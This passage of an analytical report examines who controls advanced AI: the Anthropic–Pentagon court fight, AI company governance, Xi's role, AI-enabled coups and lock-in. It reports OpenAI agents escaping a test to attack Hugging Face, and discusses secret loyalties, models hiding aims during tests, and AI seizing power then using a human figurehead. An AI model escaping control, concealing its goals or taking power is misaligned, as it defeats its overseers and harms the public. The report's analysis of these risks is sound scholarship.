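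The Washington court ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one on 25 September. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes Judge Gregory Katsas as writing that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered authorised. The decision lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar it from defence work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

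The two judges disagreed about the technical risk. Michael had warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. Lin found that it could not. The copies of Claude that the Pentagon runs do not change after delivery, and Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, alter the model or switch it off. Anthropic's limits on use existed only in a contract. Government lawyers then argued that the danger was that Anthropic might tamper with future versions before delivery. The Pentagon tests each new version, but tests cannot reliably find behaviour that a developer has deliberately hidden, so Katsas's worry has some basis. But it applies to every supplier, and the government conceded that Claude itself is no riskier than similar models.

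Anthropic's power over the Pentagon was therefore greatest before delivery, when it trained the model and decided whether to sell it. Elon Musk had a stronger kind of control in 2022, when he refused a Ukrainian request to switch on his Starlink satellite internet service near Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. His company SpaceX runs the network every day and can turn it off. A government that wants to avoid such dependence will insist on running its own copies of AI models, as the Pentagon does.

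Refusing to sell is also a weak check on a president when other companies will sell. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many suppliers who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break. But the administration had trouble doing without Anthropic. By April senior White House officials were discussing cooperation on Mythos, a new Anthropic model with strong cybersecurity skills, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun to use it.

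### States and federal regulators

Trump cannot dismiss state officials, and some of them have power over AI companies. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. In July, about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, had broken out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Bonta alleges that OpenAI developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about it. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that Bonta had singled it out over a problem that every major AI company has found.

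Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If that is right, a description of who has authority over AI systems overstates how much control anyone has over them. Nobody at OpenAI ordered the attack, which lasted about two and a half days.

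A California law that took effect in January 2026 also requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Trump has tried to weaken such laws. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists a December 2025 order meant to protect companies from "varying State laws". In that order, he told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but a president cannot repeal them. Congress could override them, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a proposal to block them for years.

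Federal regulators are much less independent of the president. The Federal Trade Commission can investigate AI companies for deceiving customers, but since *Trump v. Slaughter* the president can fire its commissioners at will. The commission may restrain a company's head but is unlikely to restrain the president. The states are more independent of him and can regulate OpenAI, but they cannot tell the Pentagon how to use a model it already has.

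### Who controls the companies

The five main American developers differ a great deal in how easily anyone could remove the person in charge.

| Company | Who holds the votes | Who could remove the chief executive |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A non-profit foundation with about a quarter of the shares appoints the company's directors | The company's board, whose members the foundation can replace |
| Anthropic | Ordinary shareholders, and a trust whose special shares let it choose most of the directors | The board |
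| Google | Founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin have just over half the votes in the parent company, Alphabet | The board, which Page and Brin can replace if they agree |
| Meta | Founder Mark Zuckerberg has about 60% of the votes with roughly an eighth of the shares | In practice, only Zuckerberg |
| xAI | SpaceX bought it in February 2026, and Musk controls SpaceX | In practice, only Musk |

Zuckerberg and Musk have the most secure positions, so key-person risk is high at their companies. Meta's directors can advise Zuckerberg, but he can outvote all other shareholders in electing them. Sundar Pichai runs Google but owns only a small part of it, and Page and Brin could remove him.

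Anthropic and OpenAI tried to avoid founder control by giving power to people with no financial stake. The members of Anthropic's trust own no shares, but a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's rules without the members' consent. At OpenAI, the foundation and the company had almost the same directors when they took their present form in October 2025, and chief executive Sam Altman sat on both boards. The foundation's power to replace the company's board is a weak check on the company if the same people sit on both boards. The attorneys general of California and Delaware attached conditions to the restructuring, including some separation between the boards, so California's Bonta has influence over OpenAI apart from his lawsuit.

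### The emails about an "AGI dictatorship"

OpenAI's founders argued about one-man control long before they had a valuable product. They started it as a non-profit in 2015, partly because they feared Google would be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. By 2017 they needed more money and were discussing setting up a company alongside the non-profit. Musk, then their main donor, wanted to be chief executive, own a majority of the shares and initially control the board.

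On 20 September 2017 two OpenAI co-founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, warned Musk and Altman in an email that the proposed structure could leave Musk with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". The email became public in 2024 through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk had said that he did not want such control, but the way he negotiated made Sutskever and Brockman doubt it. They reminded him that OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", and that he feared Demis Hassabis, head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, might create one. They argued that it made no sense to build a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose. They also asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and whether it had to do with his political goals.

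Musk replied the same day that he had had enough, and he left the board in February 2018. The email is a good early statement of the case for relying on structures rather than intentions. But the two people who sent it stood to lose influence if Musk got his way, and nobody then knew whether their preferred structure would hold under pressure.

### Altman's removal and return

In November 2023 OpenAI's non-profit board had six members and full legal control of the company. On Friday the 17th, four of them, including Sutskever, removed Altman as chief executive. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with the board, but gave no examples. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned in protest.

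The board could dismiss Altman but could not run the company without its staff and investors. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Sutskever also signed it and said he regretted his part in the removal. Five days after the dismissal, Altman was chief executive again, and three of the four directors who had voted against him were leaving the board. A law firm's review later found that trust had broken down but his conduct had not required his removal.

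Svolik's account of dictators and their allies fits these events quite well. The board had the formal right to dismiss Altman, but he needed the support of employees and investors to stay in power. Some probably backed him out of loyalty, and others had money at stake, since the company was about to let staff sell shares at an $86 billion valuation. The directors also hurt their case by explaining so little. Helen Toner, one of the four, said the following year that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Saying so at the time might have won over some of the staff.

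The OpenAI crisis weakens the claim that an independent board can restrain the head of an AI company, but it does not show that nobody can. Altman returned because several hundred skilled employees were willing to leave with him, and they could have made the same threat to force him out. They had this power only because OpenAI could not replace them.

### The party and the companies in China

Party commissions and the government share formal authority over AI in China. Xi chairs the Central Military Commission, which would control any military use. He also chairs the party's commission for cyberspace. Its office, the Cyberspace Administration of China, has supervised public chatbots since August 2023, and companies must pass a security assessment before they offer one that could influence public opinion. The Central Science and Technology Commission, created in 2023 and headed by the executive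 vice-premier, Ding Xuexiang, oversees research policy. Li Qiang's government handles most economic policy on AI, including an August 2025 plan to spread it through industry and public services.

The party also operates inside firms. Its charter calls for a party cell wherever three or more members work, although a cell in a private company often does little more than organise meetings. State investors sometimes have more direct influence. In 2021 a state-backed fund took 1% of a Beijing subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. A 2017 law also requires all organisations to cooperate with state intelligence work. Chinese companies can bargain quietly over such demands, but they could not realistically sue the defence ministry the way Anthropic sued the Pentagon.

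Jack Ma's case shows what a Chinese founder risks. In October 2020 Ma, who founded the online retailer Alibaba, criticised financial regulators in a speech. Days later they stopped what would have been the largest stock market listing in history, that of his payments company, Ant Group. He largely disappeared from public view for months, and in 2023 he gave up control of Ant. Trump also made harsh threats against Anthropic, but Amodei kept his job and won in one of two courts.

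Liang Wenfeng made his money from a hedge fund and founded the AI company DeepSeek in 2023. Company records from early 2025 showed that he controlled about 84% of it, a far larger stake than Zuckerberg has in Meta. On 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released the R1 model that made it famous, Liang attended a meeting with Premier Li Qiang. Four weeks later he joined other business leaders at a meeting with Xi. The attention brought protection and supervision. In March, the technology site The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand over their passports and could not travel abroad freely.

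Liang's shares let him overrule anyone inside DeepSeek, but would be of little use if the party wanted him out. Officials also need him, however, because they cannot easily replace a small team of leading researchers, and a purge could drive other researchers abroad or out of the field. While that remains true, the party has good reason to treat him as an asset and leave technical decisions to him.

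### Would Xi decide personally?

People who worry about Chinese leadership in AI often assume that Xi would make the important decisions himself. Some evidence supports this assumption. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that he personally ordered the halt to Ant's listing. In November 2024 he and Biden agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, a commitment no Chinese official below him could have made. He also led Politburo study sessions on AI in 2018 and April 2025, where he called for China to become self-reliant in the technology.

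But most of what Xi has said in public about AI is too general to serve as an order. An official cannot tell from "self-reliance" which laboratory should get scarce chips, or whether a model is safe to release. Others have to decide these things, and Ding's position as head of the science commission suggests that Xi delegates even some of the coordination. Xi's instructions also do not always produce the results he wants. In July 2025 he complained that province after province was investing in the same few industries, and asked whether all of them really needed to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles. Local officials had made these investments while trying to follow his priorities.

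Xi probably decides the few most important questions and can intervene in any other. He would almost certainly have the final say on whether AI may launch weapons without human approval, and perhaps on whether to accept an international limit on AI development. He would rely on what Ding, the security services and the one general left on the military commission told him rather than read the test results himself, and the purges have made bad news risky to deliver. These advisers would have no right to refuse him.

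An American president also acts on what a few officials tell him, as Trump did in February 2026. The larger difference is that, after the decision, Anthropic could publish its objections, keep selling to most of its other customers and ask a judge to intervene. There is also much less evidence about Xi, because no Chinese court has published the emails behind a decision like the one against Ant.

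### Starting, stopping, redirecting and copying a system

Command over AI consists of several abilities held by different people. Who holds them depends heavily on whether a company publishes its models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that anyone needs to run it. DeepSeek and several other Chinese companies publish theirs, while the leading American companies mostly keep the weights of their best models private.

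| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Company heads decide what to train and release. The president can order military use of models the government has obtained. | Company heads decide what to train, but public chatbots need official clearance. Xi can order military use. |
| Stop | A company can cut off customers who use its own servers, but Anthropic could not switch off the Pentagon's copies. The president can end government use, and a court can order a company to change its practices. | Regulators can close a service, and the party can remove or detain a founder. Nobody can recall weights that people have downloaded. |
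| Redirect | Developers can retrain a model. Government users can give it new tasks, within what its training allows. It is unclear whether a president could compel retraining. | Officials can demand changes and a company has little means of refusing, but its engineers have to make them. |
| Copy | Staff with access to the weights, and thieves who break in. A president would need the company's consent, or a legal power that no court has confirmed. | Anyone, where the weights are public. Otherwise company staff, and probably the state if it insists. |

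## Could AI replace the people a ruler depends on?

Xi Jinping and Donald Trump both need soldiers, officials and engineers, any of whom can refuse an order. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the legislature. Some commanders refused their orders, and legislators voted down the decree within hours. *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, a 2026 article from Forethought, a research organisation that studies advanced AI, judges that the refusals probably prevented a greater catastrophe. It warns that once AI systems replace officers and officials, there may be nobody left to refuse such orders.

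Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that an AI-enabled coup could happen even in an established democracy. In such a coup, a person or small group seizes illegitimate power by using advanced AI in place of human supporters. The paper makes a good case that AI could leave rulers much less dependent on other people, and this could happen long before AI replaced everyone. It is much less certain that a ruler could rely on such AI to obey.

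### From refusal to replacement

Even a dictator needs other people, some of whom will refuse an order, delay it or tell a journalist. Forethought argues that AI could do the work of most of the people who might refuse, if it surpassed top human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, running public administration and persuading people, and could also control robots. Developers could train such a system to obey one person, so the ruler would not have to keep earning its loyalty as he does with human supporters. He could then do without one group of supporters after another, including the allies who helped him take power.

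The security forces matter most. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes two ways they restrain a government. They can overthrow it, or let others do so, if it mistreats them or the part of the population they come from. They can also refuse particular orders, as units or as individuals. Paine's theory of dictators' armies, in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, rests on a similar point. A dictator needs an army that can defeat an uprising, but that army can betray him by staging a coup or by refusing to fight the crowd, as Nicolae Ceauşescu's did in 1989. A reliably obedient army of machines would free him from this dilemma.

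Civilians restrain rulers too, because a country works badly when too many people stop cooperating. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an August 2025 interview, Davidson gives the example of a military government in Ghana that handed back power after discontent spread through much of society. If AI could do the work of people who stopped cooperating, a strike would do the government little harm. Forethought compares this to the "resource curse", in which governments funded by oil rather than by taxes on their citizens become less accountable to those citizens. Revenue from taxing AI companies could have the same effect.

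A president could also gain control without replacing anyone. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who once worked in the Justice Department, argues in *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025) that the main limit on American presidents has always been practical. Nearly three million federal employees make more decisions than one person can follow, and they can delay a directive or quietly misread it. Rozenshtein thinks AI could read their emails and memos and compare them with a model of the president's preferences. In early 2025 Trump's officials used an AI model to sort federal employees' replies to an email offering deferred resignation. They later used AI to assess whether employees' work was essential.

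Sorting replies to a mass email is a much smaller task than supervising a government, but Rozenshtein's version of the argument requires only systems that exist now or will soon. It also fits how officials usually resist, since few refuse an order outright and many more delay, relying on nobody noticing.

### Twenty officials and one AI system

A calculation shows why replacing people with copies of one system matters, even if the system is no more obedient than they are. Suppose a ruler wants to do something illegal that requires 20 officials, any one of whom could stop it by refusing. If each independently has a 10% chance of refusing, the probability that all 20 comply is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%.

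Now suppose 20 copies of one AI system do these jobs, and that the system also refuses such an order 10% of the time. The copies have the same training and receive the same order, so they all refuse or all comply. The ruler gets his way 90% of the time. Some variations give results in between:

| Who does the 20 jobs | Probability that nobody refuses |
|---|---|
| 20 people who decide independently | 12% |
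| 10 people, and 10 copies of one AI system | 31% |
| Four different AI systems, with five jobs each | 66% |
| Two people, and AI that never refuses | 81% |
| 20 people, each of whom the ruler can replace once | 82% |
| 20 copies of one AI system | 90% |

The 10% figure is invented, and the assumption that people decide independently is doubtful. Davidson relies on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers in a coup mostly try to join whichever side they expect to win. If so, 20 officers may all comply because each expects the others to, which would make the chance of full compliance higher than 12% and the human check weaker. One public refusal may also encourage others, which would make the check stronger. The AI copies might also disagree if they saw different information about the order's purpose.

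A ruler can gain much of the same advantage without AI, as the row on replacement shows. If he can dismiss anyone who refuses and try one substitute, who also refuses 10% of the time, his chance of success rises from 12% to 82%. Xi has this power over almost everyone, and *Trump v. Slaughter* extended an American president's power to dismiss officials. But dismissals take time, and dismissed officials may go to the press or the courts.

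Two people with obedient machines are nearly as useful to the ruler as 20 copies of one AI system. Rozenshtein reports that 20 people using the Pentagon's Maven system, which analyses video with AI, can do work that once took 2,000. All 20 could still refuse, but a ruler who needs only 20 people can choose them much more carefully. A single AI system could also be a strong check on the ruler if its developers trained it to refuse illegal orders. It would have to refuse 88% of the time to stop the ruler as often as the 20 independent officials do.

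### Singular loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access

Forethought identifies three risk factors. One is singular loyalty, in which developers openly build an AI system to obey one person above law and institutions. Leaders have an obvious reason to want this, and they can defend it as normal because subordinates are supposed to follow orders. Forethought imagines a military system trained to obey both the law and the head of state, with no clear rule for when they conflict. A good rule would be hard to write because in a constitutional crisis the authorities themselves disagree about what is legal. In a war, few people might insist on settling the rule before the army deployed the system.

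An AI system with a secret loyalty appears to work for an institution but is disposed to serve one person or group. Forethought thinks the head of an AI company is the person most likely to try to create such a system, especially if AI had replaced the employees who might notice. Researchers have already trained models that conceal a purpose, but in 2025 Forethought considered the deception basic and easy to detect. Inspection methods may improve as fast as concealment methods, but an inspector with much weaker AI than the company, or with little access to its training data, would still be at a disadvantage.

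Exclusive access means one person or a small group can use AI far more capable than anyone else's. Forethought expects rising costs to reduce the number of leading developers, and expects each developer to restrict its most dangerous systems to fewer people. A government may not know what these systems can do. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that governments have little oversight of the AI that companies use internally, which would let plotters work quickly and in secret.

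Anthropic's Mythos model was an early test of this third factor. In April 2026 the company judged Mythos too dangerous for public release because of its hacking skills. It gave access to its own staff, some customers and partners such as Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, so they could find and repair weaknesses first. The May 2026 post *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos* accepts that this was sensible, but objects that a private company was deciding who could defend themselves, with no agreed rules for the choice. It also argues that such models reduce the number of people a group needs to cause serious disruption at a decisive moment.

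Mythos only partly fits the theory. Access was far from exclusive, since Google, one of Anthropic's main competitors, had it, and the post predicts that other developers will catch up soon. The case still shows that a company can keep a powerful capability to itself for a while and choose who shares it.

### A head of state who already holds office

Davidson told AXRP that he considers this kind of power grab "worryingly likely" in China and Russia, because their leaders have already taken at least half the steps. He added that in China it might cement the existing system rather than overthrow it.

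As far as outsiders can tell, Xi no longer has colleagues who could remove him, so AI would help him most with his subordinates. He keeps dismissing people he chose himself, and local officials ignore or misapply his directives. AI systems would have no careers or relatives to protect, and the party could put copies of one system in every county. That would make it harder for officials to quietly disobey Xi, and their disobedience is one of the few limits left on his power. But he would have to trust the engineers who built the system and the security officials who tested it, because he could not check their work himself.

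An automated army might even increase the harm that one disloyal person could do. A general who turns against Xi today has to persuade other officers to follow him. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that plotters could take over the AI controlling a military through political subversion, insiders or cyber-attack. A successful cyber-attack could let them command the forces rather than just disable them. This risk gives a cautious dictator a good reason to automate slowly, though one who feared his generals more than his engineers might decide otherwise.

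An American president faces far more checks but can also claim a legal right to obedience. He could say openly that military AI must follow the commander-in-chief, as soldiers do. Davidson thinks a robot army that obeyed only the president would violate the Constitution's intent, but he is not confident that its text forbids one. American troops are strongly committed to the Constitution and expect their colleagues to be too, which makes it very hard for a president to use them in a coup. With military AI, developers and buyers would decide whether the systems were built to uphold the Constitution.

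Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its AI for unsupervised killing or mass surveillance. Without AI, a president seizing power would need many willing people to do either. But the Pentagon did not ask for a model loyal to Trump.

AI could replace only people whose jobs the president controls. Trump could not dismiss the state officials and the vice-president who refused to help him overturn the 2020 election. State and local officials still run American elections, and Congress and the courts have powers that would not pass to machines in the executive branch. A president could order machines to ignore or coerce these people, but that would be much more visible than automating an office. Davidson expects a president to move gradually, ignoring one check after another and using drones to send protesters home once people realised that nobody could stop him.

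### The head of an AI company

A company head already has access to the company's best AI systems, but he has no army and no right to command one. He could openly demand obedience from AI inside the company, but in systems sold to a government, any loyalty to him would have to be secret. A president who claims the right to obedience does not need to hide it. Evidence of a secret loyalty could last for years. Davidson points out that somebody might test an old copy of a model with a method that did not exist when the company trained it.

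Davidson knows of no weapons manufacturer that has used its own products to seize power. Manufacturers depend on soldiers to operate the weapons, and several competing companies supply each army. Autonomous weapons would remove the need for soldiers, and a dominant AI developer could eliminate the competition. OpenAI's employees brought Sam Altman back in 2023 by threatening to leave, but that threat would have little effect if AI could do their research. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* adds that a small group might not need a coup, because great wealth from AI could make existing institutions obsolete.

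These arguments concern what a company head could do. AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* assumes a power-hungry chief executive and leaves readers to judge how plausible that is. That is reasonable in a scenario, but it is not evidence about any real executive. A head of state seems a more serious danger than a company head for now, because he already commands an army and does not need to hide.

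### Workers, rivals and slow adoption

Machines still need people to build, repair and supply them. Forethought quotes an estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1. But it accepts that robots need significant technical progress before they can match people at every task. Until then, technicians and factory workers could disable an automated army by stopping work.

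Forethought replies that a coup does not require a fully automated army, since small forces have succeeded before when others did not intervene. Davidson suggests that a plotter might need the loyalty of only 10% of military AI systems if the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis. That could plausibly be enough to hold a capital city for a few days. Governing a large country afterwards takes many more people or machines, and those who stood aside at first could still refuse to cooperate. Partial automation may therefore help a plotter more in seizing power than in keeping it.

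Military systems are also complicated. Davidson expects hundreds of different AI systems to control hundreds of kinds of equipment, with contractors and security officials checking the designs. Someone seeking secret control of all of them might not be able to tell in advance whether the plan would work. He sees this as a reason to hope that company heads would not take control this way, but it offers less protection against a head of state who can openly order every supplier to recognise his authority.

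Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson, asked why Congress, state governments and rival companies would not use their own AI to stop a coup, for example by detecting a plot, preparing a court case or protecting their computers. Davidson answered that AI advice does not confer authority. An opponent's system might be just as capable, but it could not issue a government permit or run on the army's robots. Opponents' AI would therefore help most before a ruler had installed his own systems, while judges, legislators and soldiers could still act on what they learned from it.

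Slow adoption helps for a similar reason. Armies are cautious, and gradual change gives legislators time to write rules. Forethought expects competition between countries to overcome some of this caution, and the Pentagon has already pressed its suppliers to loosen their terms. But slow change can also attract little opposition, because each new system may have a good justification, such as cheaper services or fewer casualties. Officials may not notice how few people still have to agree before the government acts.

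These objections don't rule out an AI-enabled coup, but together they make its likelihood hard to estimate. The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, another interview with Davidson, gives an estimate of 10% over the next 30 years. This figure is best read as one informed person's judgement, because there are no past cases from which to calculate it.

### Would the AI obey?

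A ruler who replaced people with AI would need it to obey him more reliably than they did. *Extreme power concentration*, a 2026 survey of how AI could concentrate power, assumes that developers have more or less solved the problem of making AI follow its operator, and calls this "a tall ask". The 2026 incidents with OpenAI's agents support that caution, especially the attack on Hugging Face, a target the agents chose themselves. A dictator would be alarmed if hundreds of his soldiers did the same.

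These incidents show that a leading developer cannot yet guarantee that its AI will obey. AI might still be reliable enough to help a ruler, because human subordinates are unreliable too. A system that makes many mistakes might still be useful for routine surveillance or censorship, but a ruler would want far more confidence in one used for a coup, because a failed attempt could mean prison or death.

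Scott Veitch, a legal scholar at the University of Hong Kong, argues in *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) that punishment neither motivates nor deters autonomous AI, so the law cannot hold it to account. He thinks authoritarian states are as vulnerable as democracies to losing control of it. Personalist rulers manage generals with rewards and threats that would not work on machines. They could retrain or delete a system instead, but only if they noticed the problem in time and the system did not stop them.

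Forethought argues that its warning holds even if developers fail to make AI obedient. An AI system might behave well in every test while having aims of its own, and a ruler who trusted it might use it to seize power. The coup could succeed, and the AI could later remove him. An obviously disobedient system would be much less dangerous in this respect, because few people would risk a coup with it.

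### Would an AI that seized power hand it over?

Filan suggested to Davidson that this danger might deter company heads. A chief executive who gave a model a secret loyalty to himself would have shown that models can hide their aims, so he should worry that this one was hiding aims from him too. Even if he were 95% sure of the model's loyalty, he would be accepting a 5% chance of handing power to it, and he already has a comfortable life to lose.

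Davidson was not convinced. The company might have tests it had never trained the model to pass, and these could give it good reason for confidence. He also expected secret loyalties to become possible earlier than unprompted deception, because a large research effort can hide something better than a model working alone. He doubted that adding a loyalty would worry the company much more if it was already willing to sell the model widely. But he conceded that a plotter would want to put the AI into the armed forces faster than otherwise, so real fear of losing control could hold the plotter back.

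When readers debated *AI-enabled coups*, an online post summarising Forethought's report, one commenter reasoned that if AI systems had taken over a country for someone and then "handed the power right back to that person", they were probably obedient. The coup leader would have had to trust the systems almost completely, because most people would oppose the plan and so could not help supervise them. Systems that wanted power for themselves would therefore have had an excellent chance to keep it.

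Another commenter replied that disobedient AI might still find a human leader useful and keep him in place while it gathered more power. How strongly a handover of power indicates obedience depends on how likely disobedient AI would be to do this. Suppose that before the coup there is a 50% chance that the AI is obedient, and that obedient AI always hands over power. After a handover, the probability that the AI is obedient is 100% if disobedient AI never hands over power, 67% if it does so half the time, and still 50% if it always does so.

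The second commenter added that a world which had failed to prevent coups had probably neglected AI safety too. The first partly agreed but thought they also disagreed about definitions. If the AI systems were almost certain to win in the end and kept the leader only because he was useful in dealing with other countries, he would believe he was in charge, but it would be unclear whether to call the result a human or an AI takeover.

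## Could AI make one leader's preferences permanent?

Even a ruler whose AI systems obeyed him perfectly would grow old and die. Stalin and Mao Zedong controlled their countries about as completely as anyone has, and within a few years of each man's death his successors dropped many of his policies. Lock-in means that some values or rulers become very hard to displace for a very long time. AI might cause it by helping a leader stay alive and in office, by carrying out his instructions after he died, or by spreading his values through systems that millions of people use. A dead leader's instructions would stay the same unless somebody rewrote them, because he could no longer change his mind. Values built into a popular system might last even if nobody intended them to.

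### Why totalitarian rule has not lasted

In *The totalitarian threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2008) argued that succession is a weak point of totalitarian rule, in which a state tries to control almost every part of its subjects' lives. In an early extract on the economics site Econlib (2005), he pointed out that Hitler's Reich, which was meant to last a thousand years, lasted less than thirteen before it lost a war, and that Deng Xiaoping let Chinese people return to fairly normal lives after Mao died. Caplan asked whether such regimes were bound to be short-lived or had ended by luck. If luck ended them, a future ruler who learned from their mistakes might last far longer.

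Senior members of Stalin's and Mao's own parties, not a victorious enemy, relaxed the two leaders' systems. Caplan attributes this to a dilemma that a totalitarian state faces as long as freer countries exist. Its future leaders have to learn about those countries, or the state will fall behind. But what they learn, such as how much richer foreigners are, tends to destroy their faith in the system they will inherit.

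North Korea doesn't fit Caplan's argument very well. Kim Jong Un reportedly went to school in Switzerland, yet he has kept his grandfather's system of control. What a successor stands to lose may matter more than what he has seen abroad, and a Kim who dismantled the system would risk losing a great deal. Caplan also had only a few cases to work from. Still, if his argument holds, then for a ruler's policies to last, AI would have to provide successors who understand the outside world and keep his aims anyway, or let him do without successors.

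### How AI could preserve a goal

Holden Karnofsky has argued that AI might lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years, but he later listed this idea among the weakest points of his case. In *Weak point in “most important century”: lock-in*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, he calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" and links to informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel. Lukas Finnveden, Riedel and Carl Shulman then made the case at length in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022). They argue that AI able to match people at intellectual work would make it technically possible for an institution to pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They do not say that this is likely.

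Such an institution would need a detailed record of the leader's goals. A written constitution leaves out most of what its drafters thought. A digital record could include everything he had written and said, his answers to thousands of questions about imaginary cases, and perhaps one day a working simulation of his brain.

The record also has to survive. Digital files can last indefinitely if someone keeps several copies and regularly corrects any that differ from the majority. Suppose each digit in a copy has a 1% chance of changing by accident in a given year. With three copies, the majority is wrong about a digit only if it changes in at least two of them, and the chance of that is about 0.03%. With five copies, the chance falls to 0.001%. Engineers have far more efficient methods, so storage is the easy part. Human institutions have nothing comparable, because each generation of officials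 has to learn its values from the one before, and small changes add up.

Even if the record survives intact, cases will arise that the leader never considered. Courts have this problem with old constitutions. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, for example, the justices disagreed about what an eighteenth-century text allows. *AGI and Lock-In* argues that AI could do the judges' work and estimate what the leader would have decided. The institution could keep the AI's interpretation from drifting by restarting the AI from its original stored version for each case, or by comparing the answers of many copies.

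AI would then enforce the decisions by running the army, the police and the administration, with some systems checking others for disobedience. These systems would not age, so the institution would never have to hand power to a new generation. That would solve the dilemma Caplan described, because an AI system could study a freer country as closely as necessary without coming to prefer it, provided its developers had managed to make its goals permanent.

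Developers cannot yet do that reliably. The strongest version of the argument also assumes that the institution has most of the world's economic and military power behind it, so that no outsider can defeat it. No leader today has close to that much support.

### The arithmetic of staying in power

If a ruler has the same chance p of losing power every year, the probability that he is still in place after n years is

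(1 − p)ⁿ

With a yearly risk of 5%, about 0.6% of rulers would remain after 100 years. With a yearly risk of 0.1%, about 90% would.

| Yearly chance of losing power | Still in place after 10 years | After 100 years | After 1,000 years | Time until half have fallen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 0.6% | practically none | 14 years |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 years |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 years |
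| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 years |

An annual risk of 5% is already low by historical standards. It implies an average of 20 years in power, whereas autocrats who left office for reasons other than natural death averaged about seven.

To cut his annual risk of losing power from 5% to 0.1%, a ruler would have to make almost every cause of failure much rarer. Suppose the 5% consists of 2% from plots among his allies, 2% from revolts and foreign attacks, and 1% from illness and accidents. If AI prevented every plot, the remaining 3% annual risk would still leave only about 5% of such rulers in power after a century. A leader who automated his army mainly to protect himself from his generals could therefore gain little extra time in power.

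Nobody knows how far AI could lower a ruler's yearly risk of losing power, and relying on an average estimate of that risk would understate the chance of very long rule. Suppose the yearly risk is equally likely to be 5% or 0.1%. The ruler's chance of lasting a century is then either 0.6% or 90%, which averages to about 46%. Averaging the yearly risks instead gives 2.55%, which would wrongly imply a chance of only 8%. Even if very secure rule is improbable, it may account for most of the chance that anyone rules for a very long time.

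These figures assume the risk is the same every year. A new weapon or a lost war could raise it suddenly, and a mortal ruler's risk of death rises steeply with age.

### Living to 150

Ageing can end a leader's rule even if his army is perfectly loyal. On 3 September 2025, live video of a military parade in Beijing picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin, both then 72, talking about ageing. To Vima (2025) quotes Xi as saying that 70 was once a full lifespan, but that now "at 70 you are still a child". Putin replied through an interpreter that continuous organ transplants could make people younger and perhaps immortal. According to Semafor's *Putin, Xi discuss immortality in hot-mic moment* (2025), Xi said that people could soon live to 150. Newsday (2025) reports that only parts of Xi's words were audible.

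If Xi lived to 150 and never gave up power, he would rule until 2103. But a few remarks on the way to a parade do not show that either government has a plan or a secret treatment. Semafor points out that ageing affects the whole body, so replacing one organ after another is unlikely to help much. The longest confirmed human life is that of Jeanne Calment, a Frenchwoman who died at 122. AI may speed up the search for drugs that slow ageing, but testing whether a drug worked in people would still take years, and both men are already in their seventies. A ruler who lived longer but lost his memory would also depend on whoever spoke for him.

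A much longer life could even make a ruler less secure. An ambitious official's safest choice is often to wait for the leader to die, but waiting is less attractive if the leader may live another 70 years. Some officials might then risk a plot instead. AI surveillance could deter them, so life extension would help a ruler most if he were already secure against his rivals.

### Wills, constitutions and heirs

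A leader who accepts that he will die can still try to control what happens afterwards. Al Majalla's *Xi Jinping and China's deferred succession question* (2026) speculates that Xi was thinking less about immortality than about how his system could outlive him. Earlier rulers who tried to bind their successors mostly failed, because the successors had reasons to disobey and nobody could force them to comply.

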